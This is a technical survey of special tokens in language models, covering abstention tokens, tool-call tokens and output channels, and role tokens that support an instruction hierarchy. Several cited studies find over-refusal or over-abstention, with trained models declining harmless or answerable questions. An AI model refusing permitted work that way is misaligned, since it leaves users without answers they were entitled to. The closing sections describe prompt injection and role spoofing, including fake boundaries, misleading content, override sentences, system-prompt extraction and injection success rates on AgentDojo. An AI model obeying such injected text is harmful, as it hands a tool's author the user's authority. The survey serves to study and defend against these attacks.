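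When Cohen and colleagues simply replaced the old loss with the new one, the model learned to predict the IDK token nearly everywhere. Besides the cap, they added a penalty, −log(1 − p(IDK)), at positions where the top prediction is correct. The penalty adds 0.11 to the loss if the IDK token has a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.9.

### Fewer wrong answers, and sometimes fewer right ones

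Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens and tested it on factual questions rewritten as sentences to complete. Precision is the percentage of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, and recall is the percentage of all questions that it answers correctly, so the two are equal for a model that always answers.

| Method | TriviaQA, precision | TriviaQA, recall | PopQA, precision | PopQA, recall |
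|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| IDK token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0 to 72.5 while recall stayed at 52.0. The model attempted about 72 percent of the questions (recall divided by precision). Its wrong answers fell from 48 to about 20 per hundred questions, and it gave as many right answers as before.

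The results differed on PopQA, where precision more than doubled, from 35.5 to 78.1, but the model attempted only about a quarter of the questions, and recall fell to 20.5. Per hundred questions, it gave about 59 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer right ones. This is an improvement only if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a right one.

The other two methods in the table leave the model unchanged. The confidence threshold accepts an answer only if its first token is probable enough. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and answers only if one group contains more than half of them. The IDK token clearly beat the threshold on both sets, but its lead over semantic entropy was small. On F1, which combines precision and recall, the two methods were within 1.7 points of each other on all five question sets. The IDK token's practical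 advantage over semantic entropy is that the model doesn't have to generate several answers to every question.

Thresholds may work less well on chat models, which Cohen and colleagues did not test. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), instruction tuning makes models almost as certain of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Of the answers a Qwen model gave with at least 95 percent confidence, 73.8 percent were correct. Discarding the least confident fifth raised this only to 78.9 percent.

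Recall grew steadily with size across the Pythia models, but it collapsed in the two smallest, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. The new token's starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the weight changes enormous. The models then drifted toward giving every token the same probability, and at the worst point the 160-million-parameter model got nothing right. Cohen and colleagues suspect that initializing the token differently could prevent this.

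Using the token as a signal has two further problems. The loss applies to every next word, including words that involve no fact, so the token can appear just because a sentence could continue in many ways. For summaries, Cohen and colleagues had the software ignore the token. The trained models also sometimes abstained in ordinary words, which a count of IDK tokens would miss. In a sample of 200 Mistral outputs without the correct answer, 16 percent contained something like "unknown" or "mystery" instead of a wrong fact.

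### A token that the model never writes

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) moved this loss from pretraining to fine-tuning on questions and answers. Its method, SEAL, uses the same formula and cap but replaces the IDK token with a reject token. The model never writes this token when answering. The software follows eight candidate answers at once and subtracts a penalty from each one's log probability. The penalty is the average of −log(1 − p(reject)) over the answer's positions. If two candidates have log probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2 and penalties of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are −1.9 and −1.3, so the second candidate ranks higher.

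Llama 3 8B answered 39.0 percent of PopQA questions correctly with SEAL, compared with 32.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from SEAL's wider search, because the baselines followed only one candidate. *PRISM* (2026) left out the search for this reason when it used SEAL as a baseline.

### Asking the model five times

Asking a model questions is a more direct way to find out what it knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model every question in their fine-tuning data once, then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. LLaMA-7B trained this way refused 96.6 percent of questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats, compared with 18.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But a variant that replaced the answers to questions the model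 had got wrong with phrases such as "It is impossible to know" attempted only 9.6 percent of the questions in one test on MMLU.

One attempt is a crude test of whether a model knows an answer, since it can guess right or get something wrong that it knows. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), asks the model each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and uses a second model to judge the answers. If k of the five are correct, the question gets a weight of (k + 1)/6 in the training loss, so a question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right. For questions it never gets right, the training text is the correct answer followed by an IDK token. Llama 3.2 3B got all five attempts wrong on 14 percent of the questions in SciQ (science), 48 percent in HaluEval (general knowledge)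 and 67 percent in MedQA (medicine).

The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers to which the trained models attached the token. Where the token comes before the answer, the percentages for wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Test set | Answers | R-Tuning with the IDK token | Knowledge-weighted, token first | Knowledge-weighted, token last |
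|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | correct | 50.2 | 26.8 | 11.4 |
| HaluEval | wrong | 89.5 | 77 | 56.1 |
| MedQA | correct | 75.3 | 45.2 | 21.6 |
| MedQA | wrong | 89.6 | 76 | 51.1 |
| SciQ | correct | 44.4 | 15.6 | 3.7 |
| SciQ | wrong | 73.7 | 50 | 22.2 |

The rows for correct answers give the false-abstention rate. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning in its standard form, with the token last, kept this rate between 3.7 and 21.6 percent, far below R-Tuning's. On MedQA, R-Tuning marked three-quarters of the correct answers and nine-tenths of the wrong ones, so a user could learn very little from its token. The weights contributed to the improvement, since the false-abstention rate on MedQA was 41.8 percent with equal weights.

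The drawback was that more wrong answers came without a warning, including nearly four in five of those on SciQ. Training with the token also lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.3 points compared with training with the same weighting but no token.

R-Tuning normally uses a phrase, but the researchers gave it the IDK token to make the comparison fair. Because both methods used a token, the results show that one way of choosing and weighting the training examples worked better than the other, but not whether a token works better than a phrase.

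The token also did not reliably mark questions that have no answer. On SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions such as what gives life to high-energy particles, the knowledge-weighted model attached it to 42.0 percent of answerable questions and only 16.2 percent of unanswerable ones. The model did better on two other sets, marking about 67 percent of unanswerable questions and about half of answerable ones. All of its training questions had answers, so it had learned to recognize unfamiliar facts rather than questions that nobody could answer.

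### Before or after the answer

A model that produces the token at the start of a reply can base it only on the question. At the end, the model can also use its finished answer, which may look wrong once written. A token at the start also becomes context for the answer, so the model cannot take it back. The researchers give this as the reason the last position worked better. With the token last, its probability did stay near zero until the answer was almost complete.

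The table supports a weaker conclusion, because moving the token to the end cut false abstentions by more than half but also left many more wrong answers unmarked. On all three test sets, the gap between the share of wrong answers marked and the share of correct answers marked was at least as large with the token first. The model may have just used the token less often when it came at the end. A fairer test would adjust a threshold until both versions marked the same share of correct answers, then compare how many wrong answers each marked.

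Training also doesn't match use, because the token follows the dataset's correct answer in training but has to follow the model's own wrong answer in use. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) avoids this by training on the model's own answers, each followed by a token marking it as confident or unconfident. It masks the wrong answers out of the loss, so the model learns to label them without learning to repeat them.

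A warning at the end of a response comes too late to change the answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning, when software could respond by looking something up. The marker was ordinary text, not a reserved id. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57 percent.

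Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0 to 58.7 percent, and accuracy rose from 17.7 to 28.5 percent. Some of the accuracy gain must come from better formatting, because the original model gave a final answer in the required form only 58.9 percent of the time, while the trained model nearly always did.

### Abstaining in ordinary words

Models can also abstain from answering without a special token, but they do so unreliably. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), even leading models did poorly on most of the question sets, and larger models did no better. Training can make models abstain more often, including on questions they should answer. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstentions from 57.0 to 89.7 percent, but the model then attempted only 42.7 percent of the questions it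 should have answered.

A model that abstains in words may still know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took two-choice questions on which models had picked an "Unknown" option and repeated them without that option. The models got about 66 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Software also has to recognize an abstention when there is no single token to look for. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) used a second model as a judge, with instructions that covered stated assumptions and objections to the question as well as "I don't know". Nguyen and colleagues found a cheaper way. They collected the first words of abstentions from ten models, had people check them, and ended up with a set of 17 tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Cannot", "Unclear" and "I". For each question, they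 then computed a margin,

Δ = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score among the 17),

before the model wrote anything. A negative margin means that the model is about to abstain. On one unanswerable question, the margin was 3.25, so the best opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as the best opening for an abstention, and the model answered.

The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6 percent of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then took it back. So ordinary words can be nearly as easy to read as a reserved token, at least for short factual questions. The set of words depends on how these models phrase their replies, though, and another model might open an ordinary answer with "I".

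The harder problem was that the models answered when they should have abstained. The margin was positive on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this error to a small group of components, a median of 5.2 percent of each model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. Those that pushed toward answering generally acted in earlier layers than those that pushed toward abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these components separately chose correctly 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, and cut false abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The models had therefore computed information about whether a question was answerable that did not show in their first word.

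## Tokens that call tools and separate output channels

A model with access to tools can look up a fact it lacks instead of abstaining. It can only generate tokens, so it writes its request for a search, a calculation or a payment between control tokens, and a handler carries it out.

### One call from start to finish

In the harmony format for gpt-oss, the developer describes the available tools in a message near the start of the context. *OpenAI Harmony*, the page for OpenAI's library for the format, gives an example that defines a function called get_current_weather, which takes a city and an optional temperature unit (celsius or fahrenheit). The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The table shows the call from that point on.

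| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put the tool description and the question into the context | serving software | The layout differs from the one used in training |
| Write a channel marker, the word "commentary" and the tool's name | model | It answers without a call, or names the wrong tool |
| Write a content marker and the arguments, here the city | model | The arguments are malformed or wrong |
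| Write the call marker | model | It omits the marker and invents a result |
| Stop generation, read the arguments and run the tool | handler | The tool fails |
| Add the result as a new message with the tool as its author | serving software | The result is false or misleading |
| Write the answer on the "final" channel | model | It ignores or misreports the result |

The call marker is a reserved token, so the handler can recognize a call by comparing one integer. Once the marker appears, the software can guarantee that generation stops and that no tool runs on arguments it cannot read, but not that the model was right to make the call. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss to rank tools lowest when instructions conflict, below the system, developer, user and assistant roles.

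Errors can also come from the serving software. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on Hugging Face, reports that the template released with gpt-oss-120b departed from OpenAI's guide, mostly in its handling of tool calls. vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render*, a module for serving gpt-oss, bypasses the template and uses OpenAI's own library. Its documentation warns that earlier calls must be passed as structured objects. If another part of the software has already converted them to bracketed text, the model receives its past calls in a format it wasn't trained on.

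Constrained decoding prevents malformed arguments. At each position, the software works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

p'_i = p_i / Σ_{j in A} p_j

Suppose the model is about to write the temperature unit in a tool call, and each unit is one token. It gives "kelvin" a probability of 0.7, "celsius" 0.2 and "fahrenheit" 0.1. The tool accepts only the last two, so constrained decoding rules out "kelvin" and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting call is valid, but nothing in it shows the handler that the model's first choice was a unit the tool doesn't offer. Constrained decoding also can't check whether the city is correct, because any string is valid there, and it can't finish a call that hits the output length limit.

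### What channels are for

A harmony message carries a channel label, which OpenAI describes as the message's intended visibility. The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, the commentary channel holds function calls, and the final channel holds answers for the user. The handler can use these labels to log the analysis for later review without showing it, or to hold a call to a refund tool until a person approves it. It can also delete reasoning from past turns, as OpenAI recommends.

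kani, a Python library for chat applications, does this while the reply is still arriving. Its handler keeps track of the latest control token, the channel and the recipient, and passes on only the text that the user should see. A developer can choose to show the reasoning as well, in a different color.

The channel alone is not always enough to decide whether to show a message to the user. Before a call, gpt-oss may write a preamble, a short message to the user about which tools it is about to use. Preambles and function calls can both appear on the commentary channel, so the handler has to check whether each message is addressed to a tool in order to show the preambles and hide the raw calls.

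The model chooses the channel, so the label doesn't guarantee what kind of text follows. If the model puts private reasoning in the final channel, the software will show it to the user. Tool calls are easier to control because they have no effect until the handler runs them. The system message in OpenAI's example requires function calls to go on the commentary channel, and a strict handler could reject any call that appears elsewhere.

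### Learning when to call a tool

Models also have to learn when a call is worth making. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own training examples. They showed GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, a few sample calls and let it propose more throughout a large collection of web text. The five tools included a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. They ran the proposed calls and kept those that satisfied

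min(L_none, L_call) − L_result ≥ τ.

Here L_none is the model's loss on the following text with no call, L_call is the loss with the call but not its result, and L_result is the loss with both. The threshold τ sets how much the result must lower the loss. The loss covers only the next five tokens, with the most weight on the first.

In a sentence about 1,400 participants, of whom "400 (or 29%) passed the test", the loss on the percentage might be 2.6 without a call, 2.4 with the call "400 / 1400" alone, and 0.5 with the call and its result, 0.29. Adding the result would then lower the loss by 1.9, so the call would pass a threshold of 1. With that threshold, the filter left 60,974 examples for the Wikipedia search but only 994 for the calculator. Lower loss doesn't always mean a call was useful, since an irrelevant search for "Fast train success" reduced it by 0.92.

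After fine-tuning on the filtered text, the model solved 40.4 percent of the problems in ASDiv, a set of math word problems. It solved 14.8 percent with tool calls switched off, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 14.0 percent. However, the fine-tuned model could make only one call per problem, and it had no training examples in which one tool's output became another's input.

Toolformer (Schick et al.) marked tool calls with square brackets and an arrow instead of reserved tokens, to leave the vocabulary unchanged. The software stopped generation at the arrow to insert the result. Toolformer switched calls off by setting the opening bracket's probability to zero, which would also keep the model from using that bracket in ordinary text, a problem that a reserved token avoids.

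The software could also make calls more frequent without retraining, by starting one whenever the opening bracket was among the ten most probable tokens instead of only when it was the most probable. On Web Questions, this raised the share of items with a call from 8.5 to 100 percent and accuracy from 19.3 to 26.3 percent. But calls became less selective. Under the stricter rule, the model had tended to call tools for the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

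### One token per tool

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave each tool its own token in *ToolkenGPT*. They froze a LLaMA model and added one row per tool to its output matrix, so at each position the model could predict either an ordinary token or a tool's token. When it predicted a tool's token, the software paused the answer, showed the model a few examples of that tool in use and let it write the arguments as ordinary text. The software then replaced the token with the tool's result. The tool tokens needed no rows in the input matrix because the model never had to read them.

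This greatly reduced the compute needed for training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took two minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model answered 55 percent of math questions that called for one of 13 tools. LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added throughout the network, reached 62 percent after 40 minutes on eight data-center GPUs. Listing the tools in the prompt gave 40 percent.

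The method's main advantage was that it could handle many tools. Hao and colleagues tested it with up to 234 database queries as tools, while their model's 2,048-token context could fit demonstrations of only about 30. This advantage matters less with current models, which have much longer contexts. In harmony, a tool's name is ordinary text, and a developer can add a tool by describing it, without any training.

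Learned tokens can still capture details that are missing from a tool's name. In a simulated household, one task mentioned sitting "at" a desk, but the simulator's "sit" action means "sit on", so other methods produced the instruction to sit on the desk. The model with tool tokens had learned from demonstrations to choose the chair. It completed 68 percent of 50 household tasks, compared with 38 percent for the best alternative.

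### Tokens that request and grade a search

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used control tokens to request documents and to judge them. Before each sentence, the model generates a token that indicates whether to retrieve. If the token calls for retrieval, the software fetches several passages and the model writes a candidate sentence from each. The model uses further tokens to grade the passage as relevant or irrelevant, the sentence as fully, partially or not supported by the passage, and the usefulness of the response from 1 to 5.

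The software ranks the candidates by

score = p(sentence) + Σ_G w_G s_G,

where s_G is the best grade's share of the probability within group G, and w_G is a weight that the developer sets. Suppose sentence A has a probability of 0.5 and a support score of 0.4, while sentence B has 0.3 and 0.9. If only support counts and its weight is 0.2, A wins by 0.58 to 0.48. With a weight of 1, B wins by 1.2 to 0.9. A developer can therefore favor well-supported sentences for factual questions and relax the requirement for a personal essay. The retrieval token works with a threshold, like a refusal token.

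GPT-4 graded between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of token. A smaller critic model learned to imitate these grades and agreed with GPT-4 more than 90 percent of the time for most types. The critic then inserted tokens into the main model's training text. The training loss excluded the retrieved passages. The trained models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, beat retrieval-augmented ChatGPT on four of six tasks.

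The handler always runs a search when the model requests one, but the model's grades are not guaranteed to be correct. A "fully supported" token is the model's prediction of how GPT-4 would have graded the sentence, so readers still have to check the sentence against the passage.

### Structured calls and plain language

Most services expect tool calls in JSON, a strict format of names, values and brackets. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) suspected that writing JSON makes models worse at choosing tools. In their alternative, the model thinks briefly in words, lists every available tool with YES or NO after it, and ends with a fixed phrase. A simple program reads the list, and a separate step writes the reply to the user.

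The experiment tested ten models on 32 invented messages to a customer service agent or a mental health agent. With two versions of each prompt and five repetitions, this made 6,400 trials across the two methods. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy was 69.1 percent with structured calls and 87.5 percent with the list.

But the comparison changed more than the format. The list also made the model reason first and assess every tool, and it cut the average input from 1,070 tokens to 563. A developer could ask for the same reasoning before a JSON call. The test also left out tool arguments, such as a date or an account number, which are much of the reason for using a structured format.

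A replication found a smaller and less consistent advantage for the list. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) tested 14 models and reported 62.3 percent accuracy with the list and 47.4 percent with structured calls, though three models did better with structured calls. The table gives accuracy in percent for the seven models that appear in both comparisons.

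| Model | Structured, 2025 | List, 2025 | Structured, 2026 | List, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 | 18.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78 | 95 | 69.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72 | 87 | 79.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 95 | 82.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72 | 82 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 90 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

Claude's score on structured calls fell by 66 points between the two studies, and Kimi's rose by 28. Differences this large probably come from the software between the researchers and the models, which Somma and colleagues also suspect in Claude's case. Two other models produced 627 of the 755 errors with structured calls, and one of them, Mistral 7B, has no built-in support for such calls. Without those two and Claude, the list's average lead per model shrinks from 12.5 points to 5.3. (Gemini 2.5 Pro has incomplete data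 in the replication.)

A developer can also keep the structured call and put a program inside it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary JSON calls with short Python scripts that the model passed to a single execute command, using 309 tasks that required correct arguments. Eleven of 14 models did at least as well with code, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. Three older OpenAI models lost about 20 to 27 points, mainly because they wrote line breaks in a form that made longer scripts crash.

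Code helped most clearly when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a task required between 70 and 72 of them, but a script made all 100 in the largest test. On the benchmark's ordinary parallel tasks, which need only a few independent calls, code scored 14.1 points lower on average, partly because of the crashes. The functions in these tests only recorded their arguments, so the results don't show how well scripts would work with real tools that fail or return unexpected results.

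A handler can compare a JSON call with a list of permitted tools and values before anything runs. It can't always do this with a script, which may compute its arguments as it runs, so the developer has to build the same checks into the functions that the script calls.

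## Role tokens and how models work out who is speaking

A tool's result enters the model's context in the same sequence as the user's request. If a web page contains an instruction, the model should treat the instruction as part of the page, even if a user could have typed the same words. Role tokens are meant to make this possible by labeling each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, so that training can teach the model to give each source a different amount of authority.

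### Ranking the speakers

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ranks the sources of a model's instructions. System messages come first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, then tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

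"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones. The researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, spread the parts across roles, and trained the model to give the same answer as to the whole request. For most conflicts, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. Robustness to attacks rose by up to 63 percent in the main tests and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of training, but the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

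OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure that starts from the set B_0 of all possible replies. Going down the ranks, each role's instructions permit a set of replies C_i, and

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they don't.

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for the values in Spanish, the model should follow both instructions. If the user asks for plain prose instead, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's.

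Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. The tasks were simple enough for a short program to grade, and an attacker model searched for messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranking instruction. Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Paid human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one. But in ordinary chat, the trained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent.

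A role sets only part of an instruction's authority. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, assigns an authority level to each policy and instruction. A user who asks to be roasted can override the default policy against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping to make a bomb. There are also few roles, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes them in advance. A developer who trusts one tool more than another has no role token to express the difference.

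### How much the role decides

A system message usually comes first, so a model that obeys it may be responding to its position instead of its role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of position and role by sending the same instructions to 14 open-weight models in different roles and orders. In one conflict, the operator wants field names in camelCase and the user wants kebab-case.

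These percentages count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system or developer message, Qwen 3 models followed it over a later instruction 6 to 17 percent of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models did so 12 to 42 percent of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on its instruction hierarchy, followed the operator 63 and 76 percent of the time. The models differ in other ways too, so that training may not explain the whole gap.

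In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labelled user message at the start, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so this difference may have little to do with authority. The system role did not have this disadvantage in formatting tasks, which offered no such tools.

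*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handle two conflicting instructions when they are split between the system and user roles and when both are in a single user message. Putting one instruction in the system role raised compliance with it by 45 points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system instruction in only 10 percent of conflicts.

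A linear classifier trained on Llama's internal vectors could nevertheless predict which side would win before the model replied. Its balanced accuracy was 97 percent, compared with 80 percent for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. On four of the conflicts, adding a vector derived from classifiers trained on the internal vectors raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 percent.

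These experiments measure which instruction a model obeys, which doesn't show whether it identified the speaker correctly. A model can identify each speaker correctly and still obey the wrong instruction, or it can treat text from a web page as the user's and then follow the ranking correctly.

### The correct rule

A model can identify the source of any text by finding the last genuine boundary token before it and reading the role that follows. This works as long as only the serving software can insert the boundary token's reserved id. (The next section covers how tokenizers and embeddings can protect this boundary.)

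Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, prove that a transformer with only two layers can apply this rule. Suppose the model is replying and needs to know whether the previous message came from a user or a tool. In the first layer, each role word picks up information about the token before it. In the second, the model scores every earlier position j, in outline, as

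score_j = κj + β(r_j + g_j + ηf_j)

and reads the role at the position with the highest score. Here r_j is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", g_j is 1 if a genuine boundary token comes directly before it, and f_j is 1 if ordinary text imitating a boundary does. A large β makes a role word after a boundary beat all other positions, and κ makes the latest one win.

The model ignores imitations and follows the correct rule when η = 0, and gives an imitation as much weight as a genuine boundary when η = 1. But if the training conversations contain no imitations, f_j is zero everywhere, so η has no effect on the loss and training does not push the model toward the correct rule.

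In normal data, the wording and position of a message are also good clues to its source. Short requests tend to come from users, blocks of JSON tend to come from tools, and the system message usually comes first. A model that relies on these clues may do almost perfectly in training and still be vulnerable to role spoofing, in which it mistakes text from a less trusted source for text from a more trusted one.

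### Shortcuts in fine-tuned models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether training on an instruction hierarchy makes a model's behavior depend on roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on those of Wallace and colleagues, then gave it restrictions in the system message and a request that broke them. They also inserted a sentence telling the model to ignore the restrictions. The model refused the request 99.8 percent of the time when this sentence was in the user's message, and 99.2 percent when it was in the system message, which has the authority to lift the restrictions. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100 percent for the user's message and 74 percent for the system message. The training apparently taught the model to react to the sentence wherever it appeared.

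For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmless examples and tested it on attacks, so the model could not succeed by memorizing attacks. In a typical training example, the system message was an instruction to say whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The model had to answer "Hypothetical" rather than discuss immortality.

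The trained model resisted many attacks, but it had partly learned which kinds of task to treat as instructions. When Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user texts, its output hardly changed. With swapped examples added to the training data, its resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33 to 96 percent.

The improved model relied on position. In one test, adding general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction cut the success rate from 100 percent to below 50. To rule out the effect of the added words, Wang and colleagues changed only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. The further these numbers placed the instruction from the start, the more often the model failed to treat it as an instruction.

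Training the embeddings of the boundary tokens had little effect. In a model trained without the swapped examples, this training raised resistance to extraction from 33 to 35 percent, while leaving a gap of 512 between the position numbers of the system and user text raised it to 62 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that boundary tokens are a weak signal because this format is rare in pretraining data.

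A change of language can also be a clue. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 percentage points.

### What role probes show

A role probe estimates which speaker a model associates with a piece of text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed the same passages of web text under each role's tags and trained a linear classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal vectors. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could not learn to recognize a role by its style.

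They then placed user messages from 200 real conversations under tool tags. In four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and the tool role never exceeded 20 percent. When style and tags disagreed, style had more influence on the signal the probes measured.

### Who said what

Edelman and colleagues put a conversation into each model's context, chose a snippet that appeared only once, and asked the model whether the message containing that snippet was a tool result. They then compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

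Researchers tested content cues by putting the text of several real messages into a single message, with no markers between them, and asking about a passage in the middle. They tested structure cues by filling every message with random web text, so that its style revealed nothing about the speaker, and adding imitation boundaries.

Models relied on the two cues to different degrees. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often. The results also seemed to depend on the question's wording, so they are better evidence that models use both cues than of which cue each model relies on.

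To see how training shapes this mix, Edelman and colleagues built a small artificial version of the problem. Users and tools each drew their tokens from a different random distribution, and the assistant had to reply differently to each. They trained a two-layer transformer in three stages:

- In pretraining, 90 percent of the conversations had no boundaries at all, and the rest had boundaries made of ordinary tokens.
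- In instruction tuning, every message had genuine boundary tokens.
- In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained messages whose content looked as if it came from the wrong role, while the correct reply still depended on the true role.

After instruction tuning, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and ignored fake boundaries, but misleading content caused errors. After adversarial training, it resisted misleading content, but fake boundaries caused errors. Its attention had shifted from the content to the role words, and it did not distinguish genuine boundaries from imitations. Attacks that combined both cues worked at either stage.

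The same thing happened when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the "who said what" task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on attacks left out of training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own boundaries | 0 | 0 | 100 |
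| Other imitation boundaries | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Training against each cue worked well for that cue and transferred little or not at all to the other. A developer could train against both, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist the attacks they studied. They doubt that adding more cases will reliably teach the correct rule.

### When a tool's text passes for the user's

Following the hierarchy more closely does not help if the model misidentifies the speaker. A model that mistakes part of a tool result for a user message will give it the user's authority. Training on the hierarchy may still somewhat improve how well a model identifies speakers, since Guo and colleagues' model became more robust to fake system messages it had not seen in training.

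Edelman and colleagues measured how much of the user's authority a request hidden in a tool result could gain. They tested each model on over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, using office tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents. In the control condition, the user asked for the attacker's task after the model had finished the user's original task. In the injection condition, the request came from a tool result made to look like part of the conversation.

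| Model | Carried out for the user, percent | Carried out for the tool result, percent | Ratio, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

The ratio divides the injection rate by the control rate, which adjusts for tasks that a model would not carry out for anyone. Claude Opus 5 carried out only 29.7 percent of the injected tasks, but it carried out about as few when a real user requested them. Its ratio of 103.6 percent means that the hidden request had roughly the same authority as the user's, not that every attack succeeded. The excess over 100 percent is within the margin of error.

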